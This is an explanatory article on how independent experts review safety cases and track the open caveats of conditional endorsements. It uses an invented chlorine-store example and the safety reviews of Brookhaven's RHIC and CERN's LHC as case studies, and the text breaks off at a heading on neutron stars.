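# Independent expert review of safety cases: conditional endorsement and the tracking of open caveats

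## What an independent review of a safety case is

A safety case is an organised, evidence-based argument for treating a system as safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer, meaning the body that builds or runs the system, writes it, usually to inform a decision such as whether to build, license, buy or switch on a plant. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical installations write safety cases for their regulators. More recently, researchers, governments and companies have adopted the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. An independent review is an examination of the safety case by people who did not write it and do not answer to those who did.

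A reviewer can endorse a safety case, reject it, or endorse it with conditions, such as a limit on use, a test still to run, or an assumption that nobody has proved. A conditional endorsement leaves work to be done, and somebody has to keep track of it.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough", sometimes as a number. In the paper's illustration, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more reaches one in ten million a year. The argument breaks the top claim, that the system meets the objective, into subclaims that together imply it. The evidence (tests, calculations, expert judgement, records) supports the subclaims. The scope covers the exact system and setting, the assumptions, the changes that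 would call for a new case, and how long the case is valid. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

Take an invented example. A water company wants to keep chlorine gas in a brick store near a school. Its top claim is that a leak will not expose anyone beyond the fence to a harmful concentration. Three subclaims carry the argument:

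- a detector raises the alarm within 30 seconds of a leak;
- a valve shuts off the cylinders within 15 seconds of the alarm;
- the gas that escapes in those 45 seconds is too little to do harm at the fence.

The evidence is a test log for the detector, maintenance records for the valve and a calculation of how the gas spreads. The company assumes that the mains power stays on. The case holds for at most four cylinders and for two years, after which the company has to write it again.

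A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. For example, the company tested its detector at 20 °C, but the store has no heating and drops below freezing in January. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. This one is "undermining", because it makes a piece of evidence unreliable. A report that the same detector took two minutes to respond at another site would be "rebutting", because it would be a reason to think the claim itself is false. An "undercutting" defeater attacks the inference. For example, if the leak started in the wall of a cylinder, where the valve cannot stop it, chlorine could reach the school even if all three subclaims were true.

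Under the strict rule in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), one open defeater leaves the claim it challenges unsupported, along with every claim above it, up to the top. Doubt about the cold detector therefore removes support from the 30-second subclaim, the 45-second total and the claim about the school. An unsupported claim may still be true. The detector may work well in January, and even proof that it slows down would not show that gas reaches the fence, only that the company has not yet shown that it doesn't.

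### Why outsiders

Someone at the water company could have thought of the cold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains why people who write a safety case miss such things. Their reasoning is motivated, because they set out to demonstrate that a system is safe rather than find out whether it is. They tend to look for evidence that supports their case and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour (confirmation bias). An AI developer may test for a dangerous capability with tasks that are unlikely to bring it out. None of this requires dishonesty. The engineer who tested the detector in a warm room may have used that room because the test bench was there. But the company also gains from a favourable conclusion, because it wants its chlorine delivered, so it has little reason to repeat the test in a colder room.

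As a remedy, Barrett and colleagues propose dividing the work as in a courtroom. The developer argues as well as it can for safety and challengers look for flaws, so that the two sides' biases cancel or at least correct each other. Barrett and colleagues suggest three rounds of challenge, first by the people who wrote the case, then by specialists elsewhere in the organisation, and then by third parties, with changes to the case after each round.

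"Cancel" is probably too strong. Unlike a prosecutor, who can call witnesses, an outside reviewer may have only a few weeks and documents that the developer selected. The evidence that outsiders help is also mostly testimony. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch. A participant attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. Buhl and colleagues call a capable review body essential, based on the experience of other industries, but concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases themselves work, though practitioners mostly believe they do.

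Reviewers check the safety case rather than build it again, though they may commission analyses of their own (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*). They ask whether the subclaims imply the top claim, whether the evidence bears on the subclaims and whether the assumptions are reasonable, and they may rerun a few of the tests. If the developer chose the objective, reviewers should judge that too.

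### Four verdicts

Suppose the water company had tested its detector in the cold and dealt with leaks from the cylinder wall. A reviewer who finds all this in order can give a full endorsement, a statement that the conclusion is justified as it stands. The endorsement still covers only the four cylinders and two years that the case covers.

If the cold-weather test is missing and everything else holds, the reviewer may give a conditional endorsement. The condition can be a limit ("justified as long as the store stays above 5 °C") or work to do ("justified provided that the detector passes a test at −10 °C before the winter"). The work is finished once the detector passes the test, but somebody has to monitor the temperature for as long as the store is in use.

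A reviewer may also agree with the conclusion but not with the argument. Suppose the reviewer distrusts the company's argument about the detector and valve, but notices a scrubber in the corner that the company never mentioned. The scrubber draws the room's air through a neutralising solution and could absorb the contents of all four cylinders, so the reviewer concludes that the school is safe. This is easy to mistake for an endorsement of the safety case, and the mistake could be dangerous. The company could later remove the scrubber to save money without changing anything in its safety case, even though the reviewer's conclusion depended entirely on the scrubber.

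A reviewer may refuse to endorse the safety case because they believe gas would reach the school, or because they have seen too little evidence to judge. A decision-maker who treats the store as unsafe until the company shows otherwise will withhold approval either way, but the company needs a new design in the first case and better evidence in the second.

For now, a decision-maker can probably learn more from a verdict in words, with its caveats attached, than from a single percentage. Barrett and colleagues worked through the arithmetic for a small piece of an AI safety case with seven components, each of which needs a probability. If the components are independent and the claim needs all of them, confidence in the claim is the product of the seven probabilities. If each component has the same probability *p*, 95% confidence overall requires *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is about 0.993. Hardly anyone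 could defend 99.3% confidence in a judgement about how future attackers will behave, and a complete case has far more than seven components. The formula came from Bloomfield and Rushby, who in August 2025 stopped recommending it for general use, in favour of newer methods that account for why the subclaims support the claim above them.

### The life of a caveat

A caveat is any doubt, limit or unproved assumption that a reviewer attaches to a verdict, such as "We saw no test of the detector below freezing." A condition is a caveat that somebody must resolve before a named step may go ahead. A reviewer might word this caveat as a condition: "The company may take no delivery after 1 November until the detector has passed a test at −10 °C." If the reviewer has no power over deliveries, the company can ignore that sentence. It becomes binding once a regulator puts it into a licence or a board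 makes it a term of approval.

In June the reviewer notes that the evidence for the detector looks thin. This comment is too vague to answer, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that someone should either dismiss such a doubt as unwarranted or sharpen it into a proper defeater. The reviewer sharpens it to "no evidence shows that the alarm sounds within 30 seconds below 0 °C". The company enters this in its issue register, which lists each open caveat with its owner, due point and status. For this caveat, the owner is the instrument engineer, the due point is 1 November and the status is "open".

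In September the engineer runs twenty trial leaks in a cold chamber, and the slowest alarm takes 70 seconds. These results sustain the defeater, so the company must change the argument or the store. It fits the detector with a heated housing and repeats the trials. The slowest alarm now takes 26 seconds. An inspector from the regulator reads both sets of results and records the closure, with the evidence and the name of the body that decided. If the detector had passed in September, the result would have refuted the defeater and the store could have stayed as it was.

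Either way, the entry should stay in the file. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping resolved defeaters as commentary, so that later reviewers with the same worry find it already answered. It also matters that an inspector closed the entry. If the instrument engineer had closed it, they would have been judging their own evidence, and the bias that the review was meant to correct would have returned at the last step.

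The heated housing brings a doubt of its own, since it runs on mains power. A leak during a power cut on a freezing night would find the detector cold. The company can buy a battery or live with the risk. If it assesses the risk and explicitly accepts it, the defeater becomes a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only where the likelihood that the assessment is wrong, combined with the worst consequence, falls below a threshold of concern. They sort such risks into four levels:

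| Level | Meaning | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt alone exceeds the threshold | No |
| Minor | One doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if manageable |
| Manageable | A class of minor doubts whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Many doubts of one kind are trivial even together | Yes |

In one example, ten minor doubts might be acceptable but a hundred might not be. Nobody can tell how many doubts there are without a list, which is a good practical reason to keep a register even when every entry looks harmless.

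Some risks cannot be assessed. Barrett and colleagues work through a claim that an AI company can detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. The claim allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case, and one to shut down. The defeater is that monitoring may take longer than a day. Somebody must estimate the harm from the delay before accepting this as a residual doubt, but the attack is by definition of a type nobody has seen. Accepting the doubt under these conditions is closer to taking a chance than to finding that the risk is small.

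Counting closed entries does not solve this problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that Goodenough and colleagues proposed, written *x*|*y*, where *y* is the number of defeaters identified and *x* is the number resolved. A company with a score of 3|4 has one defeater left to resolve. But a loose screw and a missing valve count equally, and if a reviewer searches carelessly and finds only one trivial defeater, the company can reach a perfect 1|1 by resolving it.

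### Independence and the choice of reviewers

Reviewers can be independent in one way and not in another. *Definition of IV&V*, a Malaysian government page on checking software, calls for a reviewing organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. For safety cases, it helps to distinguish financial, organisational and intellectual independence instead. Financial independence concerns who pays the reviewers, and whether their fee or next contract depends on their conclusion. Organisational independence concerns whom they report to, and who can dismiss them or hold back what they write. Intellectual independence is harder to see from outside. A retired engineer who designed half of the country's chlorine detectors may have no financial or organisational ties to the water company and still share every assumption its staff make.

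A more independent reviewer may also know less, so the most independent reviewer is not necessarily the best. Buhl and colleagues note that an ethics board, though more independent than an internal safety team, may have less time and less hands-on experience of AI models.

Who chooses the reviewers affects what they can see and how much influence they have. A developer that picks its own reviewers can give them quick access to confidential material, but it also decides what they see and whether to hire them again. If the developer's governing body picks them, they report to people who can overrule the safety case's authors, though those people usually want the project to succeed too. A regulator may use its own staff or appoint contractors, and it can often refuse a licence, but it has difficulty attracting enough experts on public salaries. A statute can name the reviewing body or make a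 review compulsory, so that no one may skip it when time runs short. Reviewers who appoint themselves need nobody's permission, but they usually work from public documents, and nobody has to reply to them.

With any actual review, then, there are four things to find out:

1. Who chose the reviewers?
2. What form did the verdict take?
3. Where did anyone record the caveats?
4. Who decided that the caveats were closed?

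## The Brookhaven heavy-ion collider, 1999–2000

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory on Long Island, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The machine strips gold atoms of their electrons and sends the bare nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring until they collide at 99.995% of the speed of light. The heat of the collisions frees the quarks and gluons inside protons and neutrons, producing a state of matter that filled the universe just after the Big Bang.

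In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) traces the public alarm to a March 1999 *Scientific American* article about the collider. Readers wrote in to ask whether it could make a black hole, and the magazine asked the physicist Frank Wilczek to reply. In the July issue he explained that it could not. He also mentioned, unprompted, that the collider might produce "strangelets", tiny lumps of a new form of matter, and that one might worry that a strangelet would transform the ordinary matter around it. Wilczek called this implausible too, but he compared it to "ice-9", the substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes the world's oceans, and reporters wanted to know more.

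### The panel

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, appointed four physicists to report on the disaster scenarios. They were Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek himself, then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They finished by the end of September 1999.

The four knew the subject about as well as anyone could. Jaffe had co-written one of the basic papers on strange matter in 1984. Their independence was much weaker than their expertise. The Department of Energy funded research by all four, and Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote a book on catastrophic risks, noted that each of them either planned to take part in RHIC's experiments or wanted its results for theoretical work. Jaffe had apparently also made up his mind early. Johnson quotes an interview from August 1999, during the review, in which Jaffe called the safety question "absurd"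 and said that the director had to take it seriously because ignoring it would have damaged the laboratory's reputation.

Marburger instructed the panel to collect the arguments about the safety of each scenario into one report. The panel therefore wrote the safety case itself rather than checking one written by Brookhaven, and most of the people who later reviewed the case were outsiders whom nobody had appointed.

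The resulting paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, first appeared in autumn 1999 and was revised in May 2000. It covers three scenarios, of which the strangelet was the hardest to assess. Gravity in a RHIC collision would be at most about 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force, far too weak to make a black hole. Another fear was that a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread through the universe at the speed of light. But cosmic rays, the fast particles that fill space, have collided in comparable ways about 10⁴⁷ times in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC was to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, and dividing that by the number of cosmic-ray collisions gives a bound on the risk of 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

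### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

Ordinary nuclei are made of two light kinds of quark, "up" and "down". A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays into the lighter two. But no two identical quarks can occupy the same state, so in dense matter the up and down quarks have to fill states of higher and higher energy. Turning some of them into strange quarks can then lower the total energy despite the extra mass. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that matter with many strange quarks might even be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary nuclei would not collapse into it, because many of their quarks would have to change at once.

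For RHIC to be dangerous, four things would have to be true:

- strange matter is stable in bulk without outside pressure;
- very small lumps of it last at least for a while;
- a collision between heavy nuclei can make such a lump;
- the stable form carries a negative electric charge.

In the catastrophe scenario, a strangelet would leave the collision and survive for at least 10⁻⁸ seconds, long enough to reach the shielding and come to rest there. Its negative charge would attract a positively charged nucleus. The strangelet would absorb protons and neutrons from the nucleus, release energy and become positive. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again, attract another nucleus, and so on. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram it would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth. It might eventually absorb the whole planet and leave a sphere about 100 metres in radius.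 The panel knew of nothing that would stop such an object from growing once it existed.

The sign of a strangelet's charge matters a great deal. A positive strangelet would attract electrons and repel other nuclei, so it would sit in the shielding like the nucleus of an unusual atom.

### The argument from theory

The panel gave reasons to doubt each of the four conditions. Nobody had found stable strange matter, despite vigorous searches. Surface effects make small lumps less stable than large ones, as they do for light nuclei. A negative charge would require more strange quarks than up or down quarks, although strange quarks are heavier. Stronger forces between the quarks could produce this excess of strange quarks, but they would also tend to push the lump apart.

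Producing a strangelet was one of the least likely steps toward a disaster. A strangelet is cold and dense, and a collision of heavy nuclei is at least ten times too hot for one to condense easily. Data from the AGS, an older, lower-energy accelerator at Brookhaven, suggested that each proton or neutron added to a clump makes the clump about 50 times rarer. The panel assumed that each strange quark makes it another five times rarer. At these rates, a strangelet with the mass of 20 protons and 16 strange quarks would appear about once in 10⁴³ collisions. A different model, which treats the collision as a hot gas in equilibrium, gave once in 2 × 10²⁷ collisions, which is still about 10¹⁶ times the number planned for RHIC. Both calculations were for a positively charged strangelet, and a negative one would be harder to make. Both models also predicted lower production at RHIC's higher energies.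 Experiments at the AGS and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had searched for strangelets and found none.

This arithmetic does not apply to one proposed mechanism, strangeness distillation, in which a hot drop of quarks might cool by evaporating from its surface, leaving the strange quarks behind. The panel thought this very unlikely at RHIC, where the drop would expand quickly instead of evaporating and would contain too few of the quarks the process needs. It acknowledged that the theory of the forces between quarks, though well established, could not yet predict such complicated events accurately. It still trusted the theory where the margin was many orders of magnitude, and a catastrophe would require several separate arguments to be wrong at once. These arguments are persuasive, but they do not give a probability that the theory is wrong.

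### The argument from the Moon

The second argument was meant to depend less on theory. Cosmic rays include iron nuclei, and the Moon has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to block them. Over five billion years, iron nuclei at AGS energies or higher have struck iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times. If one of these collisions had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there, the Moon would now be strange matter.

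The difficulty is whether a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would survive long enough to come to rest. RHIC's beams meet head-on at equal speeds, so a strangelet could emerge almost standing still. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, so whatever it makes tends to keep moving at great speed and may break up against other nuclei in the soil. How many strangelets would survive depends on how fast they are moving when they form, and the panel had to make an assumption about that speed.

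In the first version, the panel reasoned roughly as follows. If RHIC were just dangerous enough to make one strangelet in ten years, then at the same rate per collision, iron nuclei with RHIC's energy would have made about 10¹¹ strangelets on the Moon. Even if only one in ten million survived slowing down, about 10,000 would have come to rest. None did, so the true rate must be lower by a factor of about 10,000, and the chance of a strangelet at RHIC is at most about 1 in 10,000. The panel wrote that the case left "a comfortable margin of error", but did not write down this last fraction.

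Overall, the review fully endorsed starting the collider. It concluded that theory alone "firmly excluded" a dangerous strangelet, that cosmic-ray evidence also decisively ruled one out, and that there was no reason to delay.

### The paper from CERN

Three theorists at CERN had meanwhile found a hole in the argument from the Moon. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, supposed that collisions make strangelets only at very low speed relative to the centre of the collision. Those at RHIC would then survive, and practically none on the Moon would. This was contrary to what physicists expected, but Dar and colleagues wanted a bound that held in the worst case. (CERN was planning a heavy-ion experiment of its own, so they weren't disinterested either.)

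Dar and colleagues based their estimate on cosmic rays in space, where two heavy nuclei can collide head-on. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in the gas between stars until some of the gas formed a new star, then consume that star in an explosion that would look like a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had increased that number by half. The team therefore calculated that the probability of a RHIC collision making a slow strangelet is below 10⁻¹⁹. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk is at most 1 in 500 million a year, or 1 in 50 million over the planned ten years.

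"Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?" (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". This does not follow from the paper's bound on the risk, because if the annual risk were as high as the bound allows, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would be about 63%.

The first version of the panel's report contains a similar slip. The panel described the CERN result as 10⁸ times below "the value required for the safety of RHIC", but the value it used for comparison was the rate at which RHIC would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in its lifetime, which would not be safe. The factor of 10,000 probably seemed a "comfortable margin" because it was also measured from a rate at which catastrophe is more likely than not.

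### Kent's objections

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, criticized both the bounds and how the physicists had judged them. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), he played devil's advocate, the challenger's role described in the first section. He looked for ways the bounds could be wrong, but did not argue that the risk was large.

His simplest objection was that RHIC would collide gold with gold, while the Moon provides useful evidence only for collisions that involve iron. A gold nucleus has more than three times as many protons and neutrons as an iron nucleus. If only the heaviest nuclei can make dangerous strangelets, the Moon's survival gives no bound, whatever one assumes about the strangelets' speed. The panel had noted this limit in its analysis, but Kent complained that the conclusions omitted it.

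The supernova bound also had gaps. Strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. Those made at RHIC would then have time to start consuming the Earth, while nearly all of those made in space would decay before reaching a star. Alternatively, strangelets in space might become harmless by absorbing hydrogen, the main ingredient of interstellar gas, but grow dangerously if they met heavier nuclei on Earth.

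These contrived-sounding possibilities matter because a very small bound requires equally great confidence in every assumption behind it. In ordinary research, a physicist would rightly ignore most of them. But if there is one chance in a thousand that gold collisions make strangelets and iron collisions do not, the Moon's survival alone cannot bring the bound much below one in a thousand, even if the calculation for iron gives one in 50 billion. Kent found that neither group had addressed this question carefully.

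Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accepted the bounds for the sake of argument and asked whether they were small enough. He multiplied each one by the world's population, then about six billion:

- CERN's bound of 1 in 50 million allows for up to 120 expected deaths.
- A bound of 1 in 100,000, the weakest in the panel's revised report, allows for up to 60,000.
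- By the same arithmetic, the 1 in 10,000 that the panel had called comfortable allows for up to 600,000.

These figures are upper bounds, which Kent stressed are different from estimates, and the true risk may be zero. But if a bound is the only reassurance offered, it is the number to judge. Kent calculated that a risk of global catastrophe would have to be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year to match established policy on radiation hazards, even if future generations were given no weight. The panel's bound of 1 in 100,000 over ten years is a billion times that limit, and CERN's is two million times. Kent's standard can be disputed, but the physicists had called their bounds safe or comfortable without arguing for any standard of their own.

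An older precedent came from Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who reportedly said he would have cancelled the first bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or the oceans had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up. Kent wanted society to agree on bounds on acceptable risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and wanted people with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

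He did not dispute the theoretical arguments. He said that they were generally regarded as convincing and that relying on them alone might be defensible, but added that the case the panel originally made and publicised had not relied on them alone.

### What the revision changed

The panel corresponded with Kent and others and produced its second version in May 2000. The words about a comfortable margin and the "value required for the safety of RHIC" are gone. The panel now declined to decide what level of risk is acceptable and, for the first time, printed its bounds from the Moon as probabilities:

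| Collisions used as a stand-in for RHIC | Bound implied in 1999 | Bound printed in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | None | None |

Johnson writes that the bound for iron at RHIC's energy went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The two versions confirm this, although readers have to calculate the first figure themselves, which led to an error. Kent's 2004 journal paper gave 1 in 5,000, and Johnson repeated the number. He later found that he could not reproduce it and wrote to Kent, who corrected it in 2015.

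The bound improved tenfold because the second version accounted for strangelets that would break up at RHIC, not because of new data about the Moon. The first version had accounted for break-up only in lunar soil. Under the panel's assumption about speed, only about 2% of RHIC's strangelets would survive being stopped. The correction is reasonable, but its size shows that the bound depends on modelling choices as well as data.

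The panel also conceded that the evidence from space could fail altogether. If strangelets form only at low speed, the bound from the Moon no longer holds, and if they are also short-lived, neither does the bound from supernovae. Jaffe and colleagues called the first assumption bizarre and the second highly contrived, and pointed out that neither would make a dangerous strangelet more likely to form at RHIC. They now rested their case on theory and said that the empirical bounds were not central to it, but they kept the words "firmly excluded".

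The first version appeared to offer two lines of defence that were each sufficient alone, but the second version presents only the theoretical one that way. Kent considered the revision an adequate scientific answer, but Brookhaven's handling of it troubled him. As he understood it, the government had authorised the start partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or to tell the public that the case had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still linked to the unamended report.

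The caveats therefore ended up in a physics paper and in its critics' papers. None of them was a condition for starting the collider, and the revised report did not assign anyone to resolve them. The laboratory started RHIC in 2000.

### Who could overrule the laboratory

According to Johnson, no outside body had a duty to test Brookhaven's judgement. The Department of Energy regulates the safety of its own research. When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it gave most of the power over commercial nuclear activities to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but left the government's own research almost entirely outside that commission's authority. Proposals in the 1990s to bring the department under outside regulation failed.

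The courts offered little more. The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress allows them. The statute that permits negligence claims excludes decisions within an agency's discretion, and it provides only for compensation after the damage, which would be useless if the Earth were destroyed. The general law on administrative agencies has catch-all provisions that a judge could use to review such a decision, but it does not clearly call for that review, and Johnson expected courts to take the easier course and decline. Walter Wagner, one of the readers whose letters had started the controversy, sued in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000. Neither case led to a meaningful review of whether the risk was acceptable.

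The panel had assessed a collider that was to collide gold for ten years. By 2016 it was in its fifteenth year, it had also collided copper and uranium, and upgrades had multiplied the rate of collisions. Johnson wrote that there had been no new safety assessment as of early 2016. How much this mattered depends on which safety argument one relies on. The bounds from the Moon and from supernovae weaken in proportion to the number of collisions, but a theoretical estimate of at most one strangelet in 10²⁷ collisions is low enough that the risk would remain very small even with ten times as many.

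Asked about the upgrades in 2014, two Brookhaven physicists said the programme was safe because there had been "no issue" so far. CERN's reviewers had by then used RHIC's data in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. Johnson objected that an uneventful run could not rule out a strangelet growing unnoticed inside the Earth for years. He and Michael Baram publicly urged a federal advisory committee to consider whether the collider needed an updated assessment. In January 2016 Brookhaven's web page on the subject still referred to the 1999 report.

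## The Large Hadron Collider and its caveat about later colliders

CERN put its next collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), through more layers of review than Brookhaven had used for RHIC. The LHC occupies a circular tunnel, 27 kilometres round, under the French-Swiss border. Its designers planned for protons to collide at 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts), seven times the energy of the nearest rival. This is about the energy of two colliding mosquitoes, concentrated in two protons. By 2008, when CERN was preparing to switch the machine on, public worry had shifted from the strangelets of the RHIC debate to microscopic black holes.

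### The layers of review

CERN's management first commissioned a report from the LHC Safety Study Group, a panel of independent experts, who found in 2003 that there was no basis for any conceivable threat. Management later commissioned an update from five physicists, the LHC Safety Assessment Group. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) confirmed the earlier conclusion in light of five more years of data and theory. Four of the five worked in CERN's theory division, so the 2008 report was mostly the developer's own safety case. The fifth, Igor Tkachev, worked at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow.

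For black holes, the report relies on calculations in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008). Michelangelo Mangano was also one of the report's five authors, so the report is not independent of its main source on black holes.

The President of the CERN Council, the assembly of member states that governs the laboratory, asked the Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. The committee consisted of 20 external scientists who advise the Council. Five of them formed a panel and received two documents, the report and the black-hole paper. According to CERN Courier's *CERN Council looks forward to imminent start-up of the LHC* (2008), the panel presented its conclusions to the full committee, which approved them unanimously before the Council met on 20 June 2008.

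CERN's arrangement improved on Brookhaven's, where the director's panel wrote the safety case and nobody appointed reviewers to check it. CERN's reviewers answered to the Council rather than to the managers who had commissioned the case. They were less independent intellectually than institutionally. Panel member Peter Braun-Munzinger had co-written the model of particle production on which the report's strangelet argument depends, and the report cites another member, Gerard 't Hooft, for the claim that microscopic black holes must be able to decay. It would probably have been hard to find five people who understood the relevant physics but had not contributed to it.

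### A hundred thousand colliders

The report's basic argument is that cosmic rays have already done the experiment. A cosmic ray hits a target that is standing still, so most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. To match a 14 TeV collision between two beams, a cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, or 100,000 TeV. Ellis and colleagues counted how many cosmic rays at or above this energy have struck the Earth:

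- about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ arrive per square centimetre per second;
- the Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so about 250,000 arrive each second;
- the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, which gives a total of about 3.5 × 10²².

At its design rate, the LHC produces about a billion collisions a second in each of its two main detectors, for about ten million seconds a year. Over the planned life of the experiments, this would total about 10¹⁷ collisions per detector. Dividing the 3.5 × 10²² comparable cosmic-ray collisions on Earth by the 2 × 10¹⁷ in both detectors gives roughly 180,000 complete LHC programmes, which the report rounds to "about a hundred thousand". The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has undergone the equivalent of about a billion programmes.

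According to a note in the report's bibliography, the estimate would be lower if the cosmic rays were heavy nuclei instead of protons. A nucleus shares its energy among its protons and neutrons, so an iron nucleus, which has 56 of them, needs 56 times the energy to produce equally violent collisions. The number of cosmic rays above a given energy is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that energy, so suitable iron nuclei are about 56² times rarer, but each one supplies 56 particles to collide. The total therefore falls by a factor of about 56, to around 2,000 LHC programmes. That still leaves a wide margin for the LHC, but the composition of cosmic rays matters much more for more powerful machines.

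This count is nearly the whole safety argument for the bubble of more stable vacuum that people had also feared at RHIC, because such a bubble would spread however fast it was moving. The safety argument for black holes needs more than the count.

### Why the Earth's survival is not enough

According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make a black hole, because gravity between two particles is far too weak. Some theories add extra dimensions of space that are too small for anyone to have noticed. In these theories, gravity can become strong at very short distances, so the LHC might make black holes.

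Almost all physicists expect such a black hole to disappear in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds by giving off Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. Quantum theory also gives a more general reason to expect this, since an object that two quarks can create can usually decay into quarks again. But no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect Hawking radiation directly, so Giddings and Mangano supposed that it does not exist and asked what a stable black hole would do.

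The argument from cosmic rays has the same weakness here as the argument from the Moon had for strangelets. Black holes made by cosmic rays would move at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth, but a few of those made at the LHC might move slower than 11 kilometres a second, the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

Electric charge would stop many of the fast black holes. Most would start with the charge of the quarks that formed them, and a charged object loses energy to the atoms it passes. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth could stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop ones well above 100 TeV. Over billions of years, cosmic rays would have left many such black holes in both bodies without visible harm.

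A neutral black hole interacts only through gravity. By a rough estimate, it would have about one collision while crossing the Earth, and neither the Earth nor the Sun could stop it. But a charged black hole can only become neutral quickly through something like the Schwinger mechanism, in which its electric field creates pairs of particles from empty space. This mechanism rests on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. For the LHC to be dangerous, Hawking radiation would have to fail while the Schwinger mechanism still worked. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but considered the case anyway.

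### White dwarfs

A white dwarf is the remnant of a burnt-out star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. A line through the centre of one with exactly the Sun's mass passes through 13 × 10¹⁵ grams of matter per square centimetre, nearly two million times as much as a line through the Earth. Giddings and Mangano calculated how much matter it would take to stop a fast, neutral black hole, in units of 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre. The number of dimensions includes time:

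| Mass of the black hole | Five dimensions | Six dimensions | Seven dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 TeV | 0.09 | 0.65 | 1.8 |
| 10 TeV | 0.25 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| 14 TeV | 0.70 | 6.5 | 20.2 |

A white dwarf of the Sun's mass can stop every black hole in the table except the heaviest one in seven dimensions. A white dwarf of 1.1 times the Sun's mass provides 21 units, just enough to stop that one too. Even if every cosmic ray were an iron nucleus and every black hole had the largest mass the LHC could produce, a white dwarf would collect more than 5,000 black holes within ten million years.

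Under the same assumptions about gravity, a black hole would consume a white dwarf about 19,000 times as fast as it would consume the Earth. A white dwarf that has lasted 100 million years therefore suggests that the Earth would last roughly two trillion years, far longer than the Sun will.

The white dwarf argument is needed only if extra dimensions strengthen gravity out to about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) or more. With a shorter reach, a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun dies. The white dwarf argument rules out stable black holes wherever the reach exceeds about 1.5 nanometres, so both arguments apply from there up to about 20 nanometres.

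The stars must also have weak magnetic fields, because a strong field makes incoming cosmic rays radiate away their energy before they reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano listed eight suitable white dwarfs, with estimated ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. They acknowledged in a footnote that another measurement gave a lower mass for the oldest one, and that astronomers were working on a better distance measurement to settle the question. The argument would hold without that star, since several of the others are more than a billion years old.

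### Neutron stars

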